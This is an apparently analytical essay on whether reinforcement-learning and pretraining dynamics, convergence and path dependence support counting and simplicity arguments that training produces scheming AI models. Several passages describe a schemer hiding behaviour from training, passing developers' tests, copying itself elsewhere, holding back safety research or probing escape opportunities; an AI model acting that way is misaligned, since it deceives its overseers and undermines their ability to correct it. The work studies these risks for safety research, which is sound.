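Exact ties are common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model might reach the same correct answer by reasoning about how to help the user or by reasoning about how to avoid attention until after training. Both outputs would score 1 and keep their original relative odds. But a small difference in reward can matter a lot when the penalty is weak. The NVIDIA run used β = 0.0001, at which a reward advantage of only 0.00062 for the less likely output would turn odds of 500 to 1 against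 it into even odds.

Convergence of this kind would remove only some path dependence. Each reference model has only one optimum, so runs that differ only in their reinforcement-learning seeds would all end with the same output probabilities. But runs that started from different pretrained models could end with different probabilities, however long they lasted. If pretraining left a model with a disposition that doesn't affect reward, a converged run would keep it.

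The formula only covers prompts that the model trains on. Cheng and colleagues worked out how changes carry over to new prompts in a simplified model that chooses a reasoning strategy and then an answer. In their model, two strategies that work on exactly the same training prompts either both disappear on a new prompt or both survive and keep their original odds there too. The proof assumes that the model's internal description of each prompt never changes, which isn't true of real language models. The proof also can't distinguish a schemer from a non-schemer if both write identical outputs in training.

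### Removing the penalty or changing the reference

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* describes this as common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Khatri and colleagues also trained without one. Without the penalty, there is no longer a single best model, because any mixture of the highest-reward outputs scores equally well. Which mixture a run reaches depends on the course of its training.

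A small example shows what tends to happen. Suppose each output has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. An average step of the basic training method changes the score of y by an amount proportional to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the model's current average reward. The factor π(y) is there because training can only reinforce an output when the model produces it. If two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more common one gets reinforced more often and its lead grows.

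Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of one correct output, a 10% chance of another and a 60% chance of a wrong one, so the odds between the two correct outputs are 3 to 1. With very small steps and no KL penalty, those odds reach 24 to 1 when the model is right 99% of the time and 74 to 1 when it is right 99.9% of the time. They keep growing as long as training continues. With a KL penalty, the odds at the optimum would still be 3 to 1.

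Cheng and colleagues find the same contrast in their model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the converged model keeps the original odds among the strategies that survive. With no penalty, it ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. More training without a penalty can therefore make the result depend even more on the starting model.

Their experiments fit this only loosely. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and counted the distinct methods used. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may have been rare rather than new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in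 16 answers.

Replacing the reference model changes the calculation again. If a run converges, makes the current model its new reference and then converges again on the same rewards, the reward counts twice:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

After n such stages, the 2 becomes n, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty by n. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds. But in practice, developers reset the reference before a stage has converged. If the odds have drifted from 500:1 to 2,000:1 by then, the new reference has the drifted odds, and the penalty pulls the model toward those instead of the original ones.

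### When behaviour determines the training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, the model's behaviour influences its later training data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a resulting loop in which reinforcing successful attempts makes the model try fewer alternatives, so it finds fewer new successes and its behaviour narrows further. If nothing interrupts the loop, the model ends up confident and stops learning.

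The loop can even keep a run from finding behaviour that would earn more reward. In the simple scoring model, suppose a common method works 60% of the time and a rare one works 90% of the time. If the common method starts out 10 times as likely, the better one eventually catches up. If it starts out 500 times as likely, this takes about 35 times as long, because the model so rarely samples the better method. If a developer stops both runs after the same number of steps, the first model could easily be using the better method when the second has hardly begun to.

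That calculation uses average updates, but real runs draw a limited number of samples. At odds of 500 to 1, about 97% of groups of 16 answers contain no example of the rarer method. Whether it appears early enough to become more common is partly luck, and early updates affect what later batches contain. In real models, training on one prompt also affects answers to others, so training on an easier problem may make a rare method more common on a harder one.

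This gives reinforcement learning a source of path dependence that ordinary pretraining doesn't have. The feedback could also protect a schemer's goal. A model that understood its training could avoid ever trying the behaviour it didn't want reinforced, and training would then have no instances of that behaviour to reward.

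## What does partial convergence do to the counting argument?

The counting argument compares schemers with non-schemers that do equally well in training, so that only the number of each matters. But if two models have the same loss on every batch, the loss, which is the strongest force in training, doesn't push a run from one to the other. Only noise in the updates, weight decay, and other weaker forces that change the weights without regard to loss can do that. A run could therefore reach equilibrium in everything that affects the model's predictions and still be far from equilibrium between schemers and non-schemers.

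Hubinger comes close to this point in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, when discussing high path dependence. A deceptive model performs equally well whether it wants gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so gradient descent stops changing its goal, "except for regularization updates" such as those from weight decay. Hubinger calls this a stable equilibrium, meaning the goal stays where it is. The counting argument needs almost the opposite kind of equilibrium, in which runs have moved between goals so freely that their starting points no longer matter. The lack of updates therefore supports the high path dependence story, in which an early goal lasts, and is a problem for the counting argument.

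Schemers and non-schemers may not tie exactly on training loss. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's extra reasoning puts it at some disadvantage, but allows that such a small difference could be swamped by other influences, such as how early developers stop training. If the difference does affect training, it can quickly outweigh even a very large majority of schemer-like goals. In Carlsmith's example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A non-schemer's advantage then needs to be worth only 100 extra steps, in a run that may have a million. But a step can only rule out goals that make a difference to the update, so under an exact tie the loss never starts that halving, however long the run.

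### A two-class model

A toy model shows how much the length of training matters. Imagine a large number of runs with the same recipe, and start the clock when schemers and non-schemers become tied on loss. Let p be the share of runs whose model is a schemer. Suppose non-schemers turn into schemers at a rate u, and schemers turn back at a rate v. Then

dp/dt = u(1 − p) − vp

and the solution is

p(t) = p_eq + (p₀ − p_eq) · e^(−t/τ)

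Here p₀ is the initial share, p_eq = u/(u + v) is the equilibrium share, and τ = 1/(u + v) is the relaxation time.

Suppose equilibrium favours schemers by ten bits, or 1,024 to 1, but only 10% of runs start with a schemer. The table also shows the case where equilibrium favours non-schemers by the same factor. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Training after the tie | Schemers, if equilibrium favours them | Schemers, if equilibrium disfavours them |
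|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1τ | 19% | 9% |
| τ | 67% | 4% |
| 3τ | 95% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 0.1% |

After 0.1τ, reversing the count from a thousand to one in favor of schemers to a thousand to one against lowers the share of runs with a schemer only from 19% to 9%. The starting share matters more, since the result would be 55% instead of 19% if half the runs had started with a schemer. Knowing what early training tends to produce is therefore more useful for predicting the result of a short run than knowing the count.

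A bigger count doesn't raise the share of schemers much either. With ten thousand bits in favour of schemers instead of ten, and the same relaxation time, the share after 0.1τ is still 19%, because the equilibrium share was already close to 100%.

But a bigger count could also change the relaxation time, τ, because the count fixes only the ratio of u to v. If extra schemer-like goals make it easier for a non-schemer to become a schemer, u rises and τ gets shorter. If they only make it harder for a schemer to become a non-schemer, v falls and the early part of the curve hardly changes. When equilibrium strongly favours schemers, τ is close to 1/u, so it depends mainly on how often training turns a non-schemer into a schemer when the loss doesn't favour the change, and we can't learn that rate by counting finished models.

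### How long is the relaxation time?

Nobody has measured τ for scheming. One guess is that τ is the time weight decay takes to shrink an unsupported weight by a factor of about 2.7. With a typical weight decay, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining would then have lasted about 9τ, long enough to bring the toy model almost to equilibrium. The 10,000-step fine-tuning run in the earlier example would have lasted about 0.01τ, which would raise the share of schemers from 10% to only 11%.

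If that guess were right, the stage with enough time would probably end before scheming became a serious possibility. In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger calls deceptive alignment unlikely, though not impossible, in models that have had only pretraining, and worries more about later stages. If schemers and non-schemers first become real alternatives during reinforcement learning, only training from that point on can select between them, and nearly all the weight decay has already happened by then.

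τ could be longer or shorter than this guess. Gradients rebuild a goal that produces rewarded behaviour, so it doesn't fade like an unused weight, which would make τ longer. Noise might make τ shorter by moving a model between goals faster than weight decay does, unless the path between them crosses a barrier of settings with higher loss. In simple physical models, the wait to cross such a barrier grows like e^(barrier/noise). A barrier five times the noise level multiplies the wait by about 150. If the learning rate then falls to a tenth and the noise falls with it, the factor becomes about 5 × 10²¹. If neural networks behaved this way, τ could change by many orders of magnitude within a single run. They may not, and in the image-classifier experiments described earlier, noise pushed networks back instead of across the barrier.

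### Goals that drift

Training may move a model between two schemer-like goals much more easily than between scheming and not scheming. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that a schemer's goal might "float around" once its content stops affecting performance. Training could change a schemer's goal from making paperclips to making staples without affecting how well it performs, while turning it into a non-schemer would presumably take a larger change. The mix of schemer goals could therefore reach equilibrium long before the ratio of schemers to non-schemers did.

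Goal drift also weakens the reason to scheme. If a model that wants paperclips expects training to make it want staples anyway, behaving well doesn't protect its original goal. Carlsmith guesses that a model that knew this wouldn't play along in training at all.

The counting argument's second premise is that almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training. That is most plausible if behaving well preserves the model's goals. But the argument also assumes that training moves freely among models that perform equally well, so goals change even when behaviour is perfect. The more freely training moves among these models, the fewer goals may give a model a reason to scheme.

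A model might still scheme despite this tension, either because it doesn't know that its goal will drift or because it expects later AI systems to want similar things and so helps them gain power. But Carlsmith considers many of these alternative motives more speculative, and some require more specific goals, which would reduce the number of goals that lead to scheming.

Long training might even turn a schemer into a model that simply wants reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a schemer that never has occasion to do anything in training except pursue reward, so its other tendencies might fade from lack of use. A footnote adds that more training does not remove this effect, whereas it does eventually overwhelm the influence of pretraining. If the effect is strong enough, the right-hand column of the table applies.

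### Would the same argument predict memorisation?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), arguing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about memorisation. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything there. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise. By the counting argument's logic, training should produce networks that memorise, but in practice networks usually generalise.

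Belrose and Pope's main example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. They report that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on the other problems is too small for standard software to compute. A calculation with logarithms puts it at roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

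Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data and also to do badly on other examples. In one case, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though these bad solutions lay close to the path it took.

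Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A die is about equally likely to land on each face, but not to come to rest at each angle, since it almost never balances on a corner. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith had estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models that understand their situation, if developers use standard training methods. Alex Turner quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) and says the counting argument provides "~0 evidence".

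The parallel is a strong objection to counting functions, but it is weaker as evidence about scheming in language models. Most of the text in each pretraining batch is new, so generalisers get a lower loss than memorisers. The success of language models on new text is therefore little evidence of how training chooses between two classes with the same loss.

Grokking shows that the length of training matters here too. A network trained on modular addition can memorise its training examples first and learn the general rule only later, so someone who stopped the run early would conclude that networks memorise. Whatever led the network to the general rule was present throughout the run. Even a correct count of fully converged models can therefore give the wrong prediction for a run that stops too soon.

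### What should one count?

Carlsmith replied in the comments under the essay that it was not unreasonable to take memorisation seriously before seeing how networks behave. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it makes sense to think he may well have chosen a Chinese one. Now suppose Bob spent an afternoon playing golf in a city with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. We would have guessed wrongly about his afternoon by counting, but we learn little from that about which food he likes.

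Carlsmith says that turning the failure of the memorisation argument into evidence against scheming would require a property that training favours and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on training data and new data isn't obviously such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is another candidate, but it might favour schemers.

In Carlsmith's own, deliberately vague version of the argument, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to dismiss it, because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. This version doesn't require equilibrium, because it concerns what to believe when we know little about training. For the same reason, it gives no definite odds for the two-class model. Good evidence about the path of training would largely replace this argument.

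In a reply in the same discussion, Hubinger agrees that counting functions doesn't work and proposes counting programs instead. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of getting a program that needs n particular bits and ignores everything after them is 2⁻ⁿ. A general rule for addition needs fewer particular bits than a table of memorised answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

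To apply the count to goals, let a be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal. Let l be the number needed to specify that a goal is long-term, and b the number needed to say which long-term goal it is. Suppose a = 100, l = 60 and b = 50. Any one deceptive goal then takes 110 bits, so it is about a thousand times less likely than the aligned goal. But there are 2⁵⁰ such goals, and together they have a probability of

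2⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰

compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the aligned goal. Deceptive goals as a class are favoured by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one. The numbers are illustrative, and Hubinger doesn't claim to know the real ones. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation leaves out goals that are neither deceptive nor exactly what the developers intended but still lead to high reward. Hubinger accepted this.

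Belrose objected that the coin-tossing method strongly favors short programs, and that nothing shows neural networks do too. Hubinger defended the method as a reasonable first approximation, because networks don't generally overfit, and said its main purpose was to prevent mistakes in reasoning about counts.

Turner then asked about counting settings of the weights, which can give a very different answer from counting functions. Hubinger preferred to count settings but said nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do it. Belrose thought the correct approach was to weight each setting by its probability under the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights, but would not call that a counting argument.

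The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Belrose's weighted version is the volume V in the equilibrium formula, with the starting distribution as p₀. Mingard and colleagues compared the same quantity with real training runs and found good agreement on small, clean tasks. But no one in the discussion had an estimate of V for schemers.

| What one counts | Does the count predict memorisation? | What would make it predict the odds of scheming? |
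|---|---|---|
| Functions, all equally likely | Yes, wrongly | Training that picks evenly among functions, which experiments rule out |
| Settings of the weights, weighted by the starting distribution | No, in the small networks that researchers have tested | Equilibrium between the classes, or a training path that happens to give the same proportions |
| Programs, weighted by length | No | The same conditions, plus a close match between short programs and large volumes of weights |
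| "Lots of ways" to become a schemer | It gives memorisation some weight | Nothing would, because it supplies no definite odds |

The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the general problem. The paradox concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the circle's edge, 1/2 if it passes through a random point on a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until one specifies the sampling process.

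For a neural network, the sampling process includes the length of training. A run that stops after 0.1τ and one that stops after 3τ sample from different distributions, even with the same data and settings. According to the post, counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train systems.

### Counting as one influence among several

More recent work mostly treats counting as one consideration among several. Mallen and Shlegeris start from what training selects for. A pattern of thinking gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to reinforce it. In their simplest model, at least three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible by this measure: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high reward. Choosing among them requires what Mallen and Shlegeris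 call implicit priors. The large number of schemer-like goals is one of these, along with simplicity, speed and the habits a model picks up from imitating people in pretraining.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian inference, which combines prior odds with evidence. On this comparison, a count can only shift the odds, and other priors may shift them back. They also suggest that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. If training can miss a behaviour that would have earned more reward, it can also miss a goal that would have earned only the same reward.

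A schemer may also fall short of the maximum. Mallen and Shlegeris note that it might give up its chances of deployment to copy itself elsewhere or hold back on safety research, or it might mistake a developer's trap for a real opportunity. Any of these would break the tie and let selection act against the schemer. Developers' tests could do the same, although a competent schemer has a strong motive to pass them.

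*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study a related competition, between reasoning about how to get reward and habits that earn reward without such reasoning. However unlikely this reasoning is at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant, because the same reasoning works in all of them. Reinforcement learning can overcome the low prior here because it favors the reasoning over the habits. Variety would do less to favor one option over the other if the options were a schemer and a model that simply wants reward, since both would reason about reward in every task.

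Strong path dependence would limit all these calculations. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that gets caught cheating a few times early on and never tries again, even though a subtler version of the same trick would have succeeded. They say their approach wouldn't be much help if motivations generally formed like this. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that a model's own reflection might be the main influence on its motivations, and that these may keep changing after deployment. There would be no reason to expect such changes to produce the proportions that a count of trained models predicts.

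### Counting only the models a run can reach

If training stops long before equilibrium, one could count only the models that a run can reach from its early path in the time left. Carlsmith discusses an argument of this kind, in which a model comes to understand its training while its goal is still imperfect. Gradient descent can then raise the reward by changing the goal, probably to a nearby one that gets the maximum reward. If schemer-like goals are common enough, the nearest maximum-reward goal may be one of them.

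This avoids the equal-loss problem because the loss gradient is still changing the model when the run settles on a goal. It doesn't require training to reach equilibrium, but it does depend on how far away the goals are as well as how many there are, and distance can easily outweigh number.

Moving a model modestly closer to a non-schemer goal early in training can offset a large number of schemer-like goals. Suppose goals are points scattered through a ten-dimensional space, and on average 1,024 schemer-like goals lie closer to the model's current goal than the nearest suitable non-schemer goal does. The model will then almost certainly become a schemer. If early training halves the distance to the non-schemer goal, the volume within that distance falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and on average only one schemer-like goal is closer. If the distance halves again, the average falls to about 0.001,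 and the non-schemer goal is almost certainly the nearest. Real goals may be arranged very differently.

One reason to expect such a head start is that, as Carlsmith notes, earlier training will already have moved the model's goal towards what earns reward. If the goal is a mix of habits and impulses instead of a separate component, turning it into a long-term plan may also require new mechanisms for reasoning about training. And small steps towards a long-term goal may bring no benefit until the model is ready to play along with training, in which case gradient descent would not reinforce them. Carlsmith still finds the argument fairly worrying, because none of these obstacles is certain.

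Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a rich-get-richer effect in reinforcement learning, in which the strategies a model explores first can determine the solution it learns. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, the relevant count would cover the characters that pretraining makes available, weighted by how easily later training can bring each one out. Goals that no available character has would matter little, however many of them we can imagine.

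An outcome can be a small share of the possibilities and still be the usual result. In the comments under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the author considers all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution produces intelligent animals with legs quite readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces safe goals as reliably.

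Counting the reachable models would require evidence that researchers mostly don't have. They would have to find out what goals a model has when it first understands its training. They could then save a copy at that point, continue training it many times with different seeds and data, and see what goals each copy ends up with. This would take less compute than repeating whole runs, but researchers would still need a test that can tell a schemer from a non-schemer when both behave well.

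Researchers can avoid part of that difficulty by planting a known goal in a model. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger cites the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which researchers trained models to reason deceptively. Safety training then removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Turner considers this very weak evidence, because a planted behaviour might persist for reasons that wouldn't apply to deception a model developed by itself.

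Even without that objection, persistence would have two possible explanations. Suppose all the models start out deceptive. If equilibrium favours schemers by 1,024 to 1, about 99.9% of them will still be deceptive after 3τ. If equilibrium favours non-schemers by the same factor but the experiment lasts only 0.01τ, 99% will still be deceptive. An experiment that started with non-schemers could distinguish these cases, since 95% of the models would become schemers in the first case and almost none would in the second.

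## What does partial convergence do to the simplicity argument?

The simplicity argument relies on training favouring the simplest of all the models that would do equally well at the end. This preference among finished models has its full effect only at equilibrium. Networks also learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even in very short runs. This simple-first learning is a separate effect, but it can make the simplicity argument seem to require less convergence than the counting argument does.

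In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) distinguish their work on how networks learn simpler patterns first from explanations based on how weights translate into functions. According to those explanations, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, whichever method finds them. Mingard and colleagues' comparison with random draws supports this kind of explanation, so it is evidence about finished models, not about the order in which they learn.

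### Simple patterns come first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that a classifier first uses the simplest statistics of its inputs. For photographs, these are the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. Patterns that involve three or more pixels come later.

Belrose and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on ordinary pictures for about 65,000 steps and checking them on altered pictures during training. They edited pictures of one class, such as birds, until the averages and pairwise correlations matched those of another, such as trucks, while changing each picture as little as possible. A network that relied only on those statistics would classify the edited bird as a truck. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited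 pictures to the new class, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, the networks relied on these statistics much less, and network size made little difference.

They found something similar in the Pythia language models, which have from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test text was nonsense that matched real text only in how often single tokens, or pairs of tokens, occur. Loss on this text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000 as the models learned more of the structure of real text. The random seed had very little effect on these loss curves. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) also reports that transformers learn simpler patterns first.

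Complex functions may also take longer to reach. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, measured complexity by how sharply a network's output changes with its input. Networks that learned more complex functions followed longer paths through weight space and often ended further from where they started. A run that stops early therefore tends to stop at a fairly simple function.

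In these experiments, networks become more complex with more training because complex patterns improve their predictions. The simplicity argument depends on long training making one part of the model, its goal, simpler. Both could happen in the same run, but evidence that networks learn simple patterns first is not evidence that their goals get simpler.

### A simple goal in a complicated model

A network learns a pattern early if the pattern is simple and lowers the loss straight away. A schemer's goal might take very little code to write down, but it improves performance only if the model also understands its training, plans far ahead and works out that doing what training rewards serves the goal. Simple-first learning therefore favours crude proxies such as "go right" over a complete schemer.

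Those proxies could still become a schemer's goal later. The order of learning would then affect which goal the schemer had, but whether the model became a schemer would depend on what happened after it understood its training.

The two biases should therefore lead to different goals. Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments* that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the route doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with something close to the simplest possible long-term goal. For example, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and most stories about schemers involve goals closer to the training tasks, such as collecting gold things for ever. Training might make familiar concepts simpler to use as goals, which would explain why the goals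 resemble the tasks, but it would also make the developers' intended goal simpler to use.

What researchers know about patterns in data may also not apply to goals. A preference for simple patterns may help networks generalise because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. Carlsmith notes that a model has no "true goal" to discover in the same way, so this explanation gives less reason to expect simple goals.

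Extra complexity that is trivial in a finished model may matter more early in training. Carlsmith suggests that a weak model has few useful structures to spare, so a complicated goal takes up a larger share of them. But long-term planning also takes up a larger share of what a weak model can do. Scarcity early in training therefore doesn't clearly favour either schemers or non-schemers.

### What simplicity is worth at equilibrium

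Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a formula for how strongly an ideal learner prefers simple solutions. This learner follows Bayes' rule exactly, which corresponds to the equilibrium formula with β equal to the number of training examples. The free energy F of a group of similar solutions is minus the logarithm of the group's total in that formula, so the group with the lowest free energy is the most likely. For large amounts of data,

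F ≈ nL + λ log n

- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss of the best solution in the group.
- λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is.

λ comes from the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the group's best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With n examples, differences in loss of about 1/n are detectable, so the volume of settings still consistent with the data is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In a standard statistical model with d parameters that all matter, λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights hardly affect the output, so λ can be much smaller.

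Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a λ that is 50 higher. For the ideal learner, B becomes more likely than A when 0.001n exceeds 50 log n, at about 670,000 examples. With less data, A is more likely because it is simpler, even though it predicts slightly worse. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so a better but more complex solution always becomes more likely given enough data.

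If two groups have equal loss, as schemers and non-schemers do in Hubinger's idealisation, the terms with L cancel. Write Δλ for how much lower the schemers' λ is. Then

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) ≈ n^(Δλ)

If we treat each of 15 trillion training tokens as an example, a Δλ of just 1 gives odds of 15 trillion to one in favour of schemers, and doubling the data doubles the odds. If schemers are more complex, Δλ is negative and the odds favour non-schemers just as strongly.

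Nobody has measured λ for either group, and it is unclear even which group has the lower λ. A shorter goal might leave more weights free to vary, which would lower λ. But Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may need parameters of its own, so the schemer could be more complex overall despite its simple goal.

Carlsmith also expects a simpler goal to save very few parameters, if any. Schemers and non-schemers both need concepts such as honesty and reward to understand their training, so a non-schemer only has to point its goal at a concept it already has. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to specify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that would take about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

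That is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but it could still be decisive at equilibrium. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 50 bits give odds of about 10¹⁵ to one. If each of the 50 parameters instead added ½ to λ, the odds with 15 trillion examples would be about 10³²⁹ to one. So Carlsmith's estimate weakens the simplicity argument substantially for ordinary training runs, but hardly at all for a run that reaches equilibrium.

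### Does gradient descent follow the formula?

This ideal learner is mathematically connected to simple-first learning. Lyle's *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) relates how fast a model trains to how strongly Bayes' rule would favour it. The probability a Bayesian learner gives a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities it gave each example just before seeing it. After k examples, its loss on the next one is typically about λ/k above the best possible, so its total excess loss over n examples is roughly λ log n. A Bayesian learner therefore learns a solution with a low λ quickly.

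Gradient descent sometimes behaves like a Bayesian learner. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen, Daniel Murfet and colleagues studied a toy network that squeezes several features into two dimensions. A Bayesian learner moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss as it received more data, and SGD progressed similarly as it took more steps. Liam Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that small transformers trained on regression problems could first learn a general method, then switch to a more complex one that was specialised for their training problems and had lower loss.

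Complexity sometimes falls during training. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. It mostly rose as the loss fell, but in some stages both fell. This shows that gradient descent can simplify a network, at least when doing so doesn't prevent performance from improving.

These experiments mainly test how training trades loss against complexity. The simplicity argument concerns models with equal loss, where the evidence is weaker. In grokking, a small network moves to a simpler solution after its training loss is nearly zero. But Zhao and colleagues' transformers sometimes learned one grammar rule and sometimes another, even after 600,000 steps. With 100,000 examples and equal loss, a difference of only 0.5 in λ would favor the simpler rule by more than 300 to one. If those runs were at equilibrium, either the two rules were almost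 equally complex or a difference in loss happened to balance a difference in complexity. It seems at least as likely that each run had kept whichever rule it learned first.

### Grinding a goal down

Carlsmith describes two ways long training could change a model. It could turn a power-seeking model into a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker needs less reasoning, or turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, because a schemer has a simpler goal.

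Which of these happens depends partly on how much computation the extra reasoning takes. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps of computation one after another for each input. A schemer that uses ten of those steps to decide to play along gives up 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith generously assumes that a simpler goal saves a million parameters, the most it might take to store a concept such as honesty from scratch. That is 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. Losing 0.1% of computation seems worse than using 0.0001% more parameters, so Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it.

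The calculation is rough, as Carlsmith says. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or decide once and remember the answer. The calculation also leaves out reasoning that could take more computation, such as checking whether an apparent chance to escape is a trap.

Different forces could also drive the two changes. Cutting unnecessary reasoning can improve performance, and the gradient favours it when it does. Carlsmith suggests that if a schemer stores the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. A simpler goal wouldn't improve the performance of a reward-seeker that already does as well as it can, so only weaker forces such as weight decay would push it towards scheming. It would probably also need the reasoning that connects the new goal to good behaviour before it could lose the old goal.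 While it had both goals, it would be more complex than either a pure reward-seeker or a pure schemer. Turning a reward-seeker into a schemer therefore looks like the slower change, though this is a guess about systems nobody has observed.

Like goal drift, this would give a model less reason to scheme if the model foresaw it. Hubinger replied to Carlsmith that such a model could still reason that it should behave well, because it might be the model that training's inductive bias prefers. Carlsmith doubts this would convince a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest available.

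### Slack

Both grinding-down stories depend on training responding to very small differences. *On "slack" in training* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "slack" to mean how far a model can fall short of the best possible reward without training correcting it. Training with little slack is like a firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, while training with a lot of slack is more like a firm where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they occasionally bring in some money.

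Stopping early preserves slack because a small advantage needs time to add up. As a simple model, suppose that s measures how strongly the cost of extra reasoning pushes against schemers at each step, and g how strongly the preference for simpler goals pushes towards them. After T steps,

log odds of a schemer = starting log odds + (g − s)T

This illustration uses Carlsmith's two percentages as the strength of each push, so s = 0.001 and g = 0.000001. The step counts below come from runs described earlier.

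| Steps | Effect of extra reasoning on the odds of a schemer | Effect of a simpler goal |
|---|---|---|
| 750, as in Olmo 3's first reasoning run | Divides them by about 2 | Raises them by less than 0.1% |
| 7,400, as in Khatri and colleagues' largest run | Divides them by about 1,600 | Raises them by 0.7% |
| 447,000, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining | Divides them by about 10¹⁹⁴ | Raises them by 56% |

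Stopping training halfway halves the effect of each push on the log odds, whatever the values of s and g, but does not change the starting odds. Incomplete convergence therefore weakens the simplicity case for scheming and the speed case against it by the same proportion. The real pushes could be far weaker than assumed here, since wasting 0.1% of computation might not change the reward.

Much depends on convergence, as a comparison with the ideal learner shows. Suppose that losing 0.1% of computation is as bad as losing 0.1% of parameters, and that a schemer's extra reasoning uses 0.1% of its computation on every token. By the Chinchilla formula, this would raise the loss of a model like Llama-3-8B by about 0.00006. That is less than a hundredth of the typical difference between seeds in Kim and colleagues' runs, too little to notice in a single run. But over 15 trillion tokens, it would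 add about 900 million to the schemer's free energy. A simpler goal would subtract only about 760, even on the larger of the two estimates, which gives odds of 10³²⁹ to one. The ideal learner would therefore almost certainly reject the schemer, whereas it would almost certainly choose it if the extra reasoning used no computation.

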